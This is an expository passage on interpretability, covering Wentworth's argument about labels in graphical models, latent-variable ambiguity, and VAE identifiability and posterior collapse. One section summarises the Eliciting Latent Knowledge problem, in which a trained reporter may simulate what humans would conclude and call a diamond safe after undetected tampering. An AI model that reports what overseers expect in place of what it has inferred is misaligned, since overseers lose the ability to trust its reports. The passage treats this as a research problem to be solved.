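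Reiter makes the best practical case for using Bayesian networks anyway. In medicine, a careful randomised trial is stronger evidence than a pattern in hospital records, and a Bayesian network has an obvious place to put the trial's result. If new data arrive on how well a vaccine works against a new Covid variant in one age group, a modeller can update that part of a well-structured network and leave the rest alone. Doing the same with a neural network would probably be much harder. Reiter would not use a Bayesian network to recognise pictures of cats, because there is plenty of training data and nobody needs the answer justified.

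## The argument that labels make graphical models look transparent

The networks for the garden path and for lung cancer are easy to follow partly because their nodes have names such as "rain" and "smoker". John Wentworth (2022), an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that such names are the main reason these kinds of models seem easy to understand. He disputes the common belief that models built from logic, probability or causal diagrams are interpretable and neural networks are not.

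### Replacing the names with random strings

Wentworth's example is the garden path network. A program that computes with it multiplies and sums tables of numbers, and nothing in the calculation depends on what anyone calls the tables. The same code could model a person's sleep: the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect sleep quality, and sleep quality affects the next day's productivity. With random strings as names, the model becomes

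$$p(qv, xk, tz, mb, hw) = p(qv)\,p(xk \mid qv)\,p(tz \mid qv)\,p(mb \mid xk, tz)\,p(hw \mid mb).$$

Every probability that comes out of this network is the same as before, but hardly anyone would guess that it describes a garden.

Wentworth accepts the objection that graphical models were never meant to connect nodes to things in the world, but replies that interpretability is about this connection. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees, they count it as a success because they now know what the neuron stands for. The matching task for a graphical model is to take a node, ignore its name, and work out what it tracks. Wentworth thinks we are no better at this than at interpreting neurons, because a node called "tree" needs the same checking as a suspected tree-detecting neuron. He even suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, since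 nobody is tempted to think they understand a neuron because of its name when it has none.

Renaming the variables preserves a fair amount of information. The diagram still implies that $qv$ and $hw$ are independent given $mb$, which an analyst can test on data. It also shows that explaining away can occur between $xk$ and $tz$. The model still has 11 numbers, each a conditional probability.

Without meaningful labels, people can't use what they know about the subject to challenge the model. A doctor can object that smoking causes bronchitis only if the doctor knows which node represents smoking. Anyone can see that $mb$ has a probability of 0.9 when $xk$ is true and $tz$ is false, but nobody can judge whether 0.9 is too high.

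The shape of the graph helps little in recovering the names, because rain and the sprinkler have symmetric positions and swapping them leaves the diagram unchanged. The probabilities help somewhat more, since sprinklers run mostly in the dry season and rain falls mostly in the wet one, but a reader can use that clue only if they already know the network is about a garden.

### Nodes that someone measures and nodes that nobody does

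Wentworth's argument treats all nodes alike, but its force depends on whether anyone measures them.

Suppose the gardener records in a spreadsheet every morning whether the path is wet. If that column's heading is deleted, anyone with the gardener's instructions can restore it, because the entries were still recorded in the same way. A heading can still be wrong. If the sprinkler column records an electrical signal to a valve and the valve jams, the column no longer shows whether the sprinkler ran. The remedy is to inspect the valve, whether the column feeds a Bayesian network or a neural network. Neural networks also have inputs and outputs whose meaning comes from measurement, such as pixels and the categories that people assigned to photographs. So the labels of observed nodes are usually well founded in both kinds of model.

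Now suppose the gardener records everything except rain. Rain becomes a latent variable, and six of the network's numbers involve it. Here are two ways to fill them in:

| Probability of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Rain", in the dry season | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Rain", in the wet season | 0.60 | 1 |
| Wet path, given no sprinkler and no "rain" | 0 | 0.09 |
| Wet path, given no sprinkler but "rain" | 0.90 | 0.54 |
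| Wet path, given sprinkler but no "rain" | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Wet path, given both | 1 | 0.96 |

The spreadsheet can only reveal how often the path is wet for each combination of season and sprinkler, which is

$$p(W \mid K, S) = \sum_{R} p(R \mid S)\, p(W \mid K, R).$$

With the sprinkler off, both models give a wet path a probability of 0.09 in the dry season and 0.54 in the wet season. With it on, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.96, respectively, in both models. If the remaining tables are the same, the two models assign the same probability to every possible spreadsheet, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish them. But in Model B the node called "rain" is a copy of the season. If the path is wet on a dry-season morning and the sprinkler was off, Model A implies that it certainly rained and Model B implies that it certainly didn't.

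Six unknown numbers have to match only four observable ones, so many other models fit the observations as well as these two do. The gardener can use outside knowledge to choose among them. If weather records show rain on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days, the other four numbers must be those of Model A. A rain gauge would also work. The biopsy provides a similar anchor for the cancer node, and researchers who watch videos to name a model's units of mouse behaviour are trying to supply one. Without such an anchor, nothing in a graphical model makes a latent node match its label, and Wentworth's argument fully applies.

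### Does it matter how big the model is?

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the central point of Wentworth's post but finds its title too strong. Suppose a task takes $N$ unlabelled parameters with deep learning and a much smaller number, $M$, with probabilistic programming, in which people write probabilistic models as computer programs. If $M$ is 5 and $N$ is 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand. If $M$ is a trillion and $N$ is a quadrillion, it may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody can understand either. Byrnes would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too. People picture these systems as they usually look now, with a handful of meaningful parameters, and forget what one would look like if it had to match human intelligence.

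Another commenter doubts that $M$ would be much smaller. Probabilistic models flexible enough to compete with deep learning generally need about as many parameters. They can be much smaller only if the modeller understands the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all the usable signal.

For a network the size of QMR-DT, though, labels matter more than the number of parameters. This network for internal medicine has far more parameters than the neural decoder for the questionnaire, yet physicians could examine it one number at a time. Without its labels, it would be an unintelligible list of probabilities connecting thousands of unknown things.

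This favours another reply, that people build graphical models from concepts they already hold. The physicians behind QMR-DT began with the concept of a disease, looked for evidence about it, and only then wrote down a number. The label therefore records where the number came from. When the network gave a hormonal disorder a probability of zero, the team repairing the model needed the node's name to find the right line of the hospital statistics, even though the calculation never used it.

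Still, a label chosen by a person is only evidence of what a node represents. Because the hospital statistics often used somewhat different disease categories from QMR-DT, many nodes had the name of one category and the prior of another. Similarly, Wentworth says that variables in large programs drift away from what their names suggest, and that many common bugs are of this kind.

The reply also works only for models that people write by hand. Nobody knows how to write a graphical model by hand that recognises trees in photographs as well as a neural network does. To do as well, a graphical model would have to learn its structure from data, including latent nodes that no person chose or named. Byrnes's comparison and the reply from existing concepts therefore support the conclusion that the graphical models people have built by hand are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they give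 little evidence about a graphical model learned at the scale of a modern neural network.

A designer could try to make a learned model more readable, for example by penalising it for using many connections. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that a light penalty leaves the model about as messy as before, while a heavy one severely impairs it. The post estimates that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient, though it allows that some setting in between might make a model usefully clearer without ruining it.

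### An earlier exchange about safety

Alignment researchers had discussed much of this nine years before Wentworth's post. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a common view that engineers can verify a system more thoroughly if they can inspect its workings, but that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that a learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks is much more transparent to a programmer than one based on a complicated neural network. A footnote qualifies this claim. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that don't match human concepts is, in its words, "not necessarily any more transparent than a large ANN" (artificial neural network).

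MIRI also asks how transparency changes with scale. A system of 200 logical rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is less obvious which would be clearer with 100,000 of each. One can at least query the Bayesian network for what it implies about some matter X. In the forum discussion, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a commenter objected that this assumes the network has a node for exactly what we mean by X and that we know which node it is. Someone replied that a Bayesian network can handle many queries that don't correspond to any single node, such as the probability of one event given another. That is true, but the person asking still has to express both events using nodes whose meaning they know.

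Another participant in that discussion thought that names do harm, because reviewers who see a function named after one task will test it on that task and miss that it now performs two others, one of which fails 0.01% of the time. The participant wanted two teams to build the system separately and test each other's version without seeing the source code. Each team would then test a scrambled form of its own version, believing it to be the other team's.

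A reply to this proposal shows that structure alone can be enough to find a serious fault. Its example is quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists. Quicksort looks fast every time when tested on 1,000 large random lists, but rare inputs make it extremely slow. An attacker can find such an input by taking apart the compiled program. Compiled programs have usually lost their variable names, so the attacker has roughly the information that Wentworth's random strings leave.

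### The AI's network and the human's

Researchers have also asked whether people could understand an AI that did reason with a Bayesian network. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Some plans lead to footage of a safe diamond only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the predictor has inferred.

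Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor does inference in one Bayesian network and that humans think in terms of another. The humans may have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor may have a node for each point in space, recording what is there. Translation is easy in this example, because a reporter can check every point for the diamond and see which of the human categories the point falls under. They call a reporter that does this a direct translator.

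Training could also produce a "human simulator", which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the people who label the training examples make no mistakes, both reporters answer every example correctly, so they fit the training data equally well. They differ when a plan is too complicated for people to follow. If the camera doesn't show the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

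The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the three researchers' report, explains in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the human simulator translates the observations correctly from one network to the other and goes wrong only when it fills in the latent structure. For the hardest version of the problem, ARC assumes that the predictor's network is enormous and that a single human concept may depend on a constant fraction of its nodes.

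Christiano and colleagues don't expect real systems to work this neatly. They chose the Bayesian network because it is simple enough to analyse, and they doubt that a messier system would be easier to get honest answers from. Their work therefore supports Wentworth rather strongly, since even with an explicit graph and exact probabilities, they would still have to find out what the predictor's nodes mean.

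### When a translation must exist

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had earlier considered an AI that replaces its model of the world and has to restate its goals in terms of the new one. The paper proposes mapping each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The map must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. Models A and B of the garden show that such a map may not recover what a person meant by "rain".

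Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a translation is certain to exist. Two people, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. Each latent variable must account for the whole connection between the observations, so that

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid \Lambda) = p(x_1 \mid \Lambda)\,p(x_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

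Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob chose. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has one exactly when her variable can also be computed from either observation alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Alice needs the extra condition because Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent variable, since once $X_1$ is known, it has no connection with $X_2$ left to explain. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same reasoning, of $X_2$. Conversely, Bob's variable must contain whatever both observations reveal, because that information has to pass through any variable that explains their connection.

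Model B does exactly this. On mornings when the sprinkler was off, rain is the only link between the season and the wet path, and Model B replaces it with the season. Nothing about Model A's rain variable rules out this replacement, since neither the season nor a dry path determines whether it rained. Temperature is much harder to replace. In a gas at equilibrium, any large enough portion reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of distant portions are independent once the temperature is known. Two physicists with different theories of the gas should therefore be able to translate each other's term for temperature.

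Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem still applies when there are small errors, though its guarantee weakens as they grow. Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs that concepts converge in practice, such as babies learning words from a handful of examples and engineers merging separately trained neural networks. This is more hopeful than the 2022 post. If a human concept is a natural latent, then any model that makes the same predictions and explains the same connection must contain it in some form, whether or not it is named. But someone still has to find it, and the requirement that the predictions match is demanding. In the vault example, the dangerous plans are those whose outcomes the AI can predict and people can't.

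### Variables defined by their labels

Yu and Varshney (2026), in *Information Lattice Learning as Probabilistic Graphical Model Structure Learning*, describe a method that avoids the problem for some variables by building each variable's label into its definition. They observe that an ordinary graphical model can describe a distribution compactly and still leave its variables "semantically opaque". Information lattice learning instead starts from criteria that people can state, such as whether a number is odd, and uses each one to sort all possible outcomes into groups. The group that an outcome falls into becomes a new variable, and the probabilities of the groups form a "rule".

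In one example, Tom and Jerry each play a piano, one note at a time. One criterion is whether Jerry's note, $J$, is higher than Tom's, $T$, and its rule might be that this happens with probability 0.97. Another criterion is whether Tom plays a black key, which might have probability 0.83. Renaming the first criterion $qv$ would lose nothing, because the model includes its definition, $J > T$.

The method then has to turn a few rules back into a full distribution. Suppose a loaded die comes up odd with probability 0.6 and shows 4 or less with probability 0.7. Many distributions satisfy both rules, so the method picks one that is as even as possible. If "even" means having the highest entropy, the answer is 0.21 for each of 1 and 3, 0.14 for each of 2 and 4, 0.18 for 5 and 0.12 for 6. This distribution is a graphical model with two factors,

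$$p(x) \propto \phi_1(\text{parity of } x)\,\phi_2(\text{size of } x),$$

and both factors have a clear meaning. If the real die favours 6 in a way that these rules miss, the method has to add a rule about parity and size together. In choosing rules, it weighs how well they reproduce the data against how many there are, how uncertain they are and how complicated they are to describe. An ordinary learning algorithm that cares only about fit would accept an unintelligible factor if it improved the likelihood.

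This answers Wentworth for the variables it covers, but all of them are functions of the data. Parity, for example, is as observable as the die itself. Rain in the incomplete spreadsheet is not a function of the other four columns, so no way of sorting the rows can define it. Yu and Varshney also acknowledge that their rules summarise observations and don't reveal causes without further assumptions, and that a rule involving many variables can make message passing computationally demanding.

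The method also requires outcomes that people can sort by a stated criterion. This is easy for dice and piano notes. For photographs, mirror symmetry can be defined exactly in terms of pixels, but nobody can write down such a definition for "contains a tree". In practice, people would have to use a trained classifier to sort the photographs and check whether its "tree" output tracks trees.

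## Variational autoencoders for images

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Some causes of the pictures' appearance are easy to name, such as the intended digit, the slant of the writing and the thickness of the pen. The latent variables of a VAE fitted to the pictures need not correspond to causes like these, because the researcher supplies only the pictures, a standard Gaussian prior and a flexible decoder, which are not enough to determine what any latent variable stands for.

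### Rotating the latent space

Suppose a VAE with two latent variables has come out perfectly, so that $z_1$ is slant, $z_2$ is thickness, and the decoder $f$ turns them into a picture. Now take any rotation matrix $R$ and define a second model with

$$z' = Rz, \qquad f'(z') = f(R^\top z').$$

The new decoder undoes the rotation and then does whatever the old one did. The prior density, $p(z) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-\|z\|^2/2}$, depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation changes neither distances nor areas, so $z'$ has the same standard Gaussian distribution as $z$. Substituting $z = R^\top z'$ then gives

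$$p'(x) = \int p\big(x \mid f(R^\top z')\big)\,p(z')\,dz' = \int p\big(x \mid f(z)\big)\,p(z)\,dz = p(x).$$

Any given picture has the same probability under both models, so we can't tell the models apart, no matter how many pictures we have. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) use this argument in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* to introduce the identifiability problem of deep latent-variable models.

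Rotating the latent space changes the posterior. A digit with a slant of 1 and average thickness is at $(1, 0)$ in the original model and at about $(0.71, 0.71)$ after a 45-degree rotation. In the rotated model, increasing $z'_1$ alone makes digits both more slanted and thinner.

The rotated decoder need not be more complicated than the original, so a preference for simple models would not rule it out. The small network for the questionnaire starts by computing $W_1 z + c_1$, and replacing $W_1$ with $W_1 R^\top$ rotates its latent space without adding parameters.

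VAE training sometimes favours particular axes because the recognition network gives each latent variable its own mean and standard deviation, which makes the approximate posterior an ellipse aligned with the axes. If a picture shows slant precisely but thickness only vaguely, the true posterior is a long, narrow ellipse. Rotating the latent space turns this ellipse diagonal, so the recognition network can no longer match it and the ELBO falls. Since this preference comes from a simplification in the inference, there is no general reason for the favoured axes to be the meaningful ones.

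### Scrambling that a linear model cannot do

Factor analysis has the same problem on a smaller scale. Replacing the loadings $B$ with $BR^\top$, where $R$ is any orthogonal matrix, leaves $BB^\top$ and therefore the covariance of the data unchanged. The ambiguity is one angle for two factors and 45 angles for ten, plus some choices of sign. Each rotated factor is still a fixed weighted sum of the original ones. Psychologists usually choose the rotation that brings as many loadings as possible close to zero. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the angles, leaving only the order, sign and scale of the factors undetermined.

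A neural decoder allows far more than rotation. Write the two latent variables in polar coordinates, as a distance $r$ from the origin and an angle $\varphi$, and turn each point by an angle that grows with its distance:

$$(r, \varphi) \;\to\; (r,\ \varphi + 90^\circ \cdot r).$$

Each ring around the origin rotates as a whole, so the density doesn't change and the distribution is still a standard Gaussian. But the point $(1, 0)$ moves to $(0, 1)$, while $(2, 0)$ moves to $(-2, 0)$. Digits that differ only in slant used to lie on a straight line and now lie on a spiral. A moderate slant appears only in the second latent variable, and a strong slant only in the first, with a minus sign. A neural decoder can undo this swirl, which no linear decoder could do. The angle could also be any other smooth function of the distance, so infinitely many scrambled versions of the model fit the pictures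 equally well.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this problem is general. Nobody can recover independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them without further assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a model with a flexible decoder is unidentifiable under any prior that is the same for every picture. This is easy to see when the latent variables are independent, because one can stretch the scale of each until it is Gaussian, apply the swirl, and then reverse the stretching.

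Khemakhem and colleagues call everything a VAE learns beyond the distribution of pictures "quite meaningless". This is fair for individual latent variables but a little harsh for the latent space as a whole. A smooth scrambling of that space keeps neighbouring points close together, so a compact cluster of sevens stays in one piece, although its shape and distance from other clusters may change.

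### When the decoder ignores its latent variables

In latent-variable collapse, the latent variables carry no information about the picture, whereas scrambled ones still do. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) prove exactly when collapse happens in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior if and only if $p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every value of $z$. They call a latent variable non-identifiable when its value doesn't affect the likelihood, which is a much narrower use of the word than in the rotation argument. A rotated VAE's latent variables are identifiable in this sense, because different values still produce different pictures.

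The proof takes only a few lines, but it changed the explanation for collapse, which earlier researchers had often attributed to neural networks or to variational inference. Wang and colleagues consider a model that picks one of two clusters, draws a Gaussian variable from it and passes this variable through a flexible decoder. They fit it to 5,000 points that form two well-separated clusters. One best-fitting solution recovers the clusters. In another, the two clusters are identical Gaussians and the decoder turns their shared distribution into two clumps. The cluster label then makes no difference, and its posterior is 50:50 for every point.

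Maximizing the ELBO can favor the collapsed solution. In that solution, the true posterior equals the prior, which the recognition network can reproduce exactly, so the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. An informative solution with the same likelihood cannot have a higher ELBO.

Wang and colleagues also produced collapse in a linear model with two latent variables and five measurements, using a sampling method instead of variational inference. As they increased the noise, the posterior approached the prior. Collapse can therefore occur without neural networks or variational methods, though a posterior close to the prior is correct when the measurements are mostly noise. The theorem doesn't cover one common case, since a poor variational approximation can collapse even when the exact posterior does not.

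Whether a decoder for images can manage without its latent variables depends on how it handles the pixels. If it treats them as independent given $z$, the latent variables have to account for every correlation in the picture. Biroli, Welling and Vitelli (2026), in *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders*, put a number on this. Cut the picture into any two parts, $x_A$ and $x_B$. Then

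$$I(x; z) \ge I(x_A; x_B),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The latent variables must carry at least as much information about the picture as one part carries about the other. However, many modern decoders draw the pixels one at a time, each conditioned on those already drawn. The earlier pixels can then carry the information, and the inequality no longer applies.

Dieng tested a decoder of this kind, called PixelCNN, at several depths. In an ordinary VAE, the latent variables enter such a decoder only at the start. Dieng's remedy, the skip VAE, feeds them into every layer:

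$$h^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(W_h\, g(h^{(l)}) + W_z\, z\big).$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$, $g$ is that layer's own transformation and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The term $W_z z$ is called a skip connection. On MNIST, with 20 latent variables, Dieng got these results:

| Decoder layers | Active latents, VAE | Active latents, skip VAE | Mutual information, VAE | Mutual information, skip VAE |
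|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 8.56 | 8.56 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 7.95 | 8.20 |
| 6 | 11 | 13 | 7.53 | 7.93 |
| 9 | 8 | 13 | 6.55 | 7.80 |

A latent variable counts as active if the variance of its posterior mean across images is at least 0.01. As the ordinary VAE's decoder grew from one layer to nine, its ELBO improved from −89.64 to −83.06, but 12 of its 20 latent variables became inactive. The skip VAE had a slightly better ELBO at every depth, and fewer of its latent variables became inactive. On Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, the nine-layer ordinary VAE had 11 of 20 latent variables active, while the nine-layer skip VAE had all 20 active.

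On MNIST the collapse is only partial. Telling ten equally common digits apart takes $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats of information, and even the worst model in the table has 6.55. Dieng also trained classifiers to recognise digits from the 50 latent variables of each of two nine-layer models. The classifiers were right 97.2% of the time with the ordinary VAE and 98.1% with the skip VAE.

Latent variables are harder to keep active when the data is text. In an ordinary VAE trained on questions and answers from Yahoo, none of the 32 latent variables was active, and adding skip connections raised the number only to one. A different training method, which refines each approximate posterior by further optimisation, kept 14 active, or all 32 when combined with skip connections.

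Skip connections make it easier for the decoder to use its latent variables but don't guarantee that it will, since training could still set $W_z$ close to zero. They also don't solve the rotation problem. Rotating $z$ by a matrix $R$ leaves the images unchanged if each $W_z$ is replaced with $W_z R^\top$ and the first layer is adjusted in the same way.

Wang and colleagues build the decoder from functions that never send two latent values to the same output, so the likelihood has to depend on $z$. They prove that this prevents an exact collapse, although two latent values could still lead to almost identical distributions. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing, the share of active latent variables rose from 10% in an ordinary VAE to 100%, and the fit to new pictures also improved. The method requires more computation, which may grow with the square of the number of parameters.

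### More than 12,000 attempts at disentanglement

In the late 2010s many researchers hoped to get meaningful latent variables by changing the training objective. They called a representation disentangled if each latent variable corresponded to one factor of variation, such as the size or position of an object. The best-known method, the beta-VAE, multiplies the penalty in the ELBO by a number $\beta$, usually greater than one:

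$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

An identity that Biroli and colleagues use for another purpose shows what the larger penalty does. Averaged over the data, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\text{average KL} = I(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of latent values over all the pictures together. Penalising the last term pushes $q(z)$ towards the prior, under which the latent variables are independent. Researchers hoped that independent latent variables would line up with slant, thickness and so on. Penalising $I(x; z)$, however, removes information about the picture and so encourages collapse. Wang and colleagues actually include a beta-VAE among the methods for preventing collapse, but with $\beta = 0.2$.

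Some later methods penalised dependence between the latent variables more directly. The rotation argument still applies to these methods, because the components of a standard Gaussian remain independent after rotation.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) formalised this objection as a theorem and tested it in a very large experiment. They proved that for any set of independent latent variables, there are infinitely many transformations that mix every variable into every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged. Learning disentangled variables from unlabelled data is therefore impossible without inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) in both the model and the data.

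Models and datasets always have some biases, and these might happen to be helpful. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. They tried six strengths of the penalty for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting. They knew the factors behind each picture, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

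The methods generally met their training objectives, but this did not reliably produce disentangled variables. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. Some of the trained models were good, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify them without labels.

They also found no sign that more disentangled variables help models learn later tasks from fewer examples, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting such variables. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that different measures of disentanglement do not always identify the same models as disentangled.

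The methods for choosing a model without labels were unreliable even on these datasets, which had a few clear factors that photographs of streets or faces lack. The experiment does not prove that every such method must fail.

### An extra variable that fixes the axes

Khemakhem and colleagues supply the missing information through an additional observed variable, $u$, recorded alongside each picture. It could be a class label, the time of the recording or almost anything else that affects the latent variables. The prior now depends on it:

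$$p(x, z \mid u) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z \mid u), \qquad x = f(z) + \varepsilon.$$

In the identifiable VAE, the latent variables must be independent given $u$, and their distributions must change with $u$.

Suppose $u$ records whether each writer was in a hurry. Slant and thickness both have a variance of 1 among careful writers, but among hurried writers the variance of slant is 4 and that of thickness is still 1. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, the careful writers still form a round cloud. The hurried writers form an elongated cloud that now lies diagonally, so the two rotated variables have a correlation of 0.6 within that group. The model requires independence within each group, so this rotation is no longer allowed.

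The theorem also has to exclude swirls and every other nonlinear scrambling. It assumes that each latent variable's distribution given $u$ has the form

$$p(z_i \mid u) = \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big).$$

A Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on $u$ is an example with $k = 2$, in which the functions $T_{ij}$ are $z_i$ and $z_i^2$. With $n$ latent variables, the main conditions are:

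- The decoder $f$ never sends two latent values to the same output.
- The noise $\varepsilon$ is of a kind that does not erase information about the distribution of $f(z)$. Gaussian noise qualifies.
- The functions $T_{ij}$ are differentiable and none is a linear combination of the others.
- There are $nk + 1$ values of $u$, from $u_0$ to $u_{nk}$, for which the matrix $L$ with columns $\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)$ is invertible. In other words, $u$ changes the latent variables in enough different ways.

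The key step of the proof is a subtraction. Suppose two models agree on the distribution of pictures for every $u$. Khemakhem and colleagues first remove the noise from both sides, then take logarithms. Each side becomes a sum of terms that depend only on the picture, terms that depend only on $u$, and the products $T_{ij}(z_i)\lambda_{ij}(u)$. Subtracting the equation for $u_0$ from each of the others cancels everything that depends on the picture alone, including the complicated terms that describe how each decoder stretches the space. If $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the latent values that the two models assign to the same picture, this leaves

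$$L^\top T(z) = \tilde L^\top \tilde T(\tilde z) + b.$$

Because $L$ is invertible, $T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c$ for some matrix $A$ and vector $c$, so $T(z)$ and $\tilde T(\tilde z)$ are related by a linear map and a shift rather than by an arbitrary nonlinear function.

If $k$ is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, a further theorem reduces $A$ to little more than a reordering, so each recovered latent variable is a function of a single true one. For example, the model's seventh variable might encode slant, reversed and on a stretched scale, but it would not mix slant with thickness. Someone still has to inspect the images to learn that the seventh variable is slant.

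One exception that matters in practice is when the latent variables are Gaussian and $u$ shifts only their means. The rotational ambiguity then remains, because one can rotate the latent space and move the centres of the groups to match. A label that changes the average slant but not how much slant varies therefore does not remove the ambiguity.

The condition on $u$ can be demanding. If both means and variances vary across groups, the theorem requires $2n + 1$ groups for $n$ latent variables. MNIST has ten groups when $u$ is the digit's label, so the theorem covers at most four latent variables. Dieng's models with 20 latent variables would need 41 groups.

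### Can anyone check the conditions?

An analyst can easily count the groups and can compute the matrix $\tilde L$ from the fitted model. The proof implies that if the condition on $u$ holds for the true model, $\tilde L$ must be invertible, so a nearly singular $\tilde L$ is a warning that the condition may fail. Khemakhem and colleagues argue that the condition almost always holds if the parameters $\lambda$ vary randomly and independently from group to group. However, real groups may differ in only one or two respects.

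The other assumptions concern the process that made the pictures, and nobody can check them fully. Different values of the latent variables must produce different pictures. A designer can build a decoder with this property, but the real process may lack it, since turning a plain white ball leaves its photograph unchanged. The true latent variables must also be independent within each group, but among hurried writers, those in the greatest hurry may both slant more and press more lightly. Finally, the variable $u$ must affect the picture only through the latent variables. If $u$ is the scanner that digitised the page, it probably changes the pixels directly. A good fit does not prove that these assumptions are true, although a poor fit can reveal that something is wrong.

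The theorem also assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that neither this result nor a closely related one by Hyvärinen and colleagues shows how many examples are enough. For a VAE, the recognition network must also be able to represent the true posterior, and training must find the best solution.

Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the result covered discrete data, such as images with only black and white pixels. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that something similar may be true.

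Their main test used artificial data built to meet the conditions. They generated five latent signals in 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, mixed them with a neural network and used the segment as $u$. They matched each recovered variable with the true signal it resembled most, and the average correlation was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two models from the disentanglement literature did much worse. The test shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true, but not how often they are true of photographs.

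Some researchers have also restricted the decoder so that each measurement depends on only a few latent variables, as in certain models of gene expression. Others have replaced the Gaussian prior with a graphical model, as in models of mouse behaviour.

### Latent spaces small enough to plot

If the latent axes have no fixed meaning, one option is to look at the whole latent space instead of relying on the axes. Martinez and Williams (2026), in *Quasi Monte Carlo Methods Enable Extremely Low-Dimensional Deep Generative Models*, make this possible by using only one, two or three latent variables. VAEs typically have between 32 and 128, so researchers need a separate method to project them onto a two-dimensional plot, and the projection may add distortions.

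With so few dimensions, the integral that makes VAEs necessary becomes manageable. Martinez and Williams spread $m$ points evenly over the latent space and average:

$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(x \mid z_j).$$

The posterior probability of each grid point is its share of this sum, so the model needs no recognition network. The approach is impractical much beyond two dimensions, because a grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and $10^{40}$ in twenty.

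They compared it with two-dimensional VAEs that had the same decoder, on MNIST, photographs of faces, and the calls of zebra finches and gerbils. Their model fitted the data better and produced clearer, more varied samples in every case. Larger VAEs still did better, especially on faces, where two latent variables could not capture fine detail.

Martinez and Williams also used a dense grid of 6,724 points to compute the posterior implied by each trained VAE's decoder. The recognition network's ellipse often matched it poorly. So besides the ambiguity of the latent space, the recognition network can give a picture a latent position that is wrong under the VAE's own decoder.

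A two-dimensional latent space can be scrambled like any other, but readers can interpret it without naming its axes. They can decode an image at every grid point and view the results as a map, with sevens in one region and nines in another. Distances on this map can mislead because scrambling stretches some regions and shrinks others. A better measure of the distance between two points is how much the decoded image changes along the path between them, which scrambling does not affect.

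Similar caution applies to apparent clusters, because they can depend on the prior. In *VampPrior Unleashed*, Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) fitted models with up to 40 possible clusters to data that had three. The model used all 40 with one prior and exactly three with another.

### Latent variables tied to known quantities

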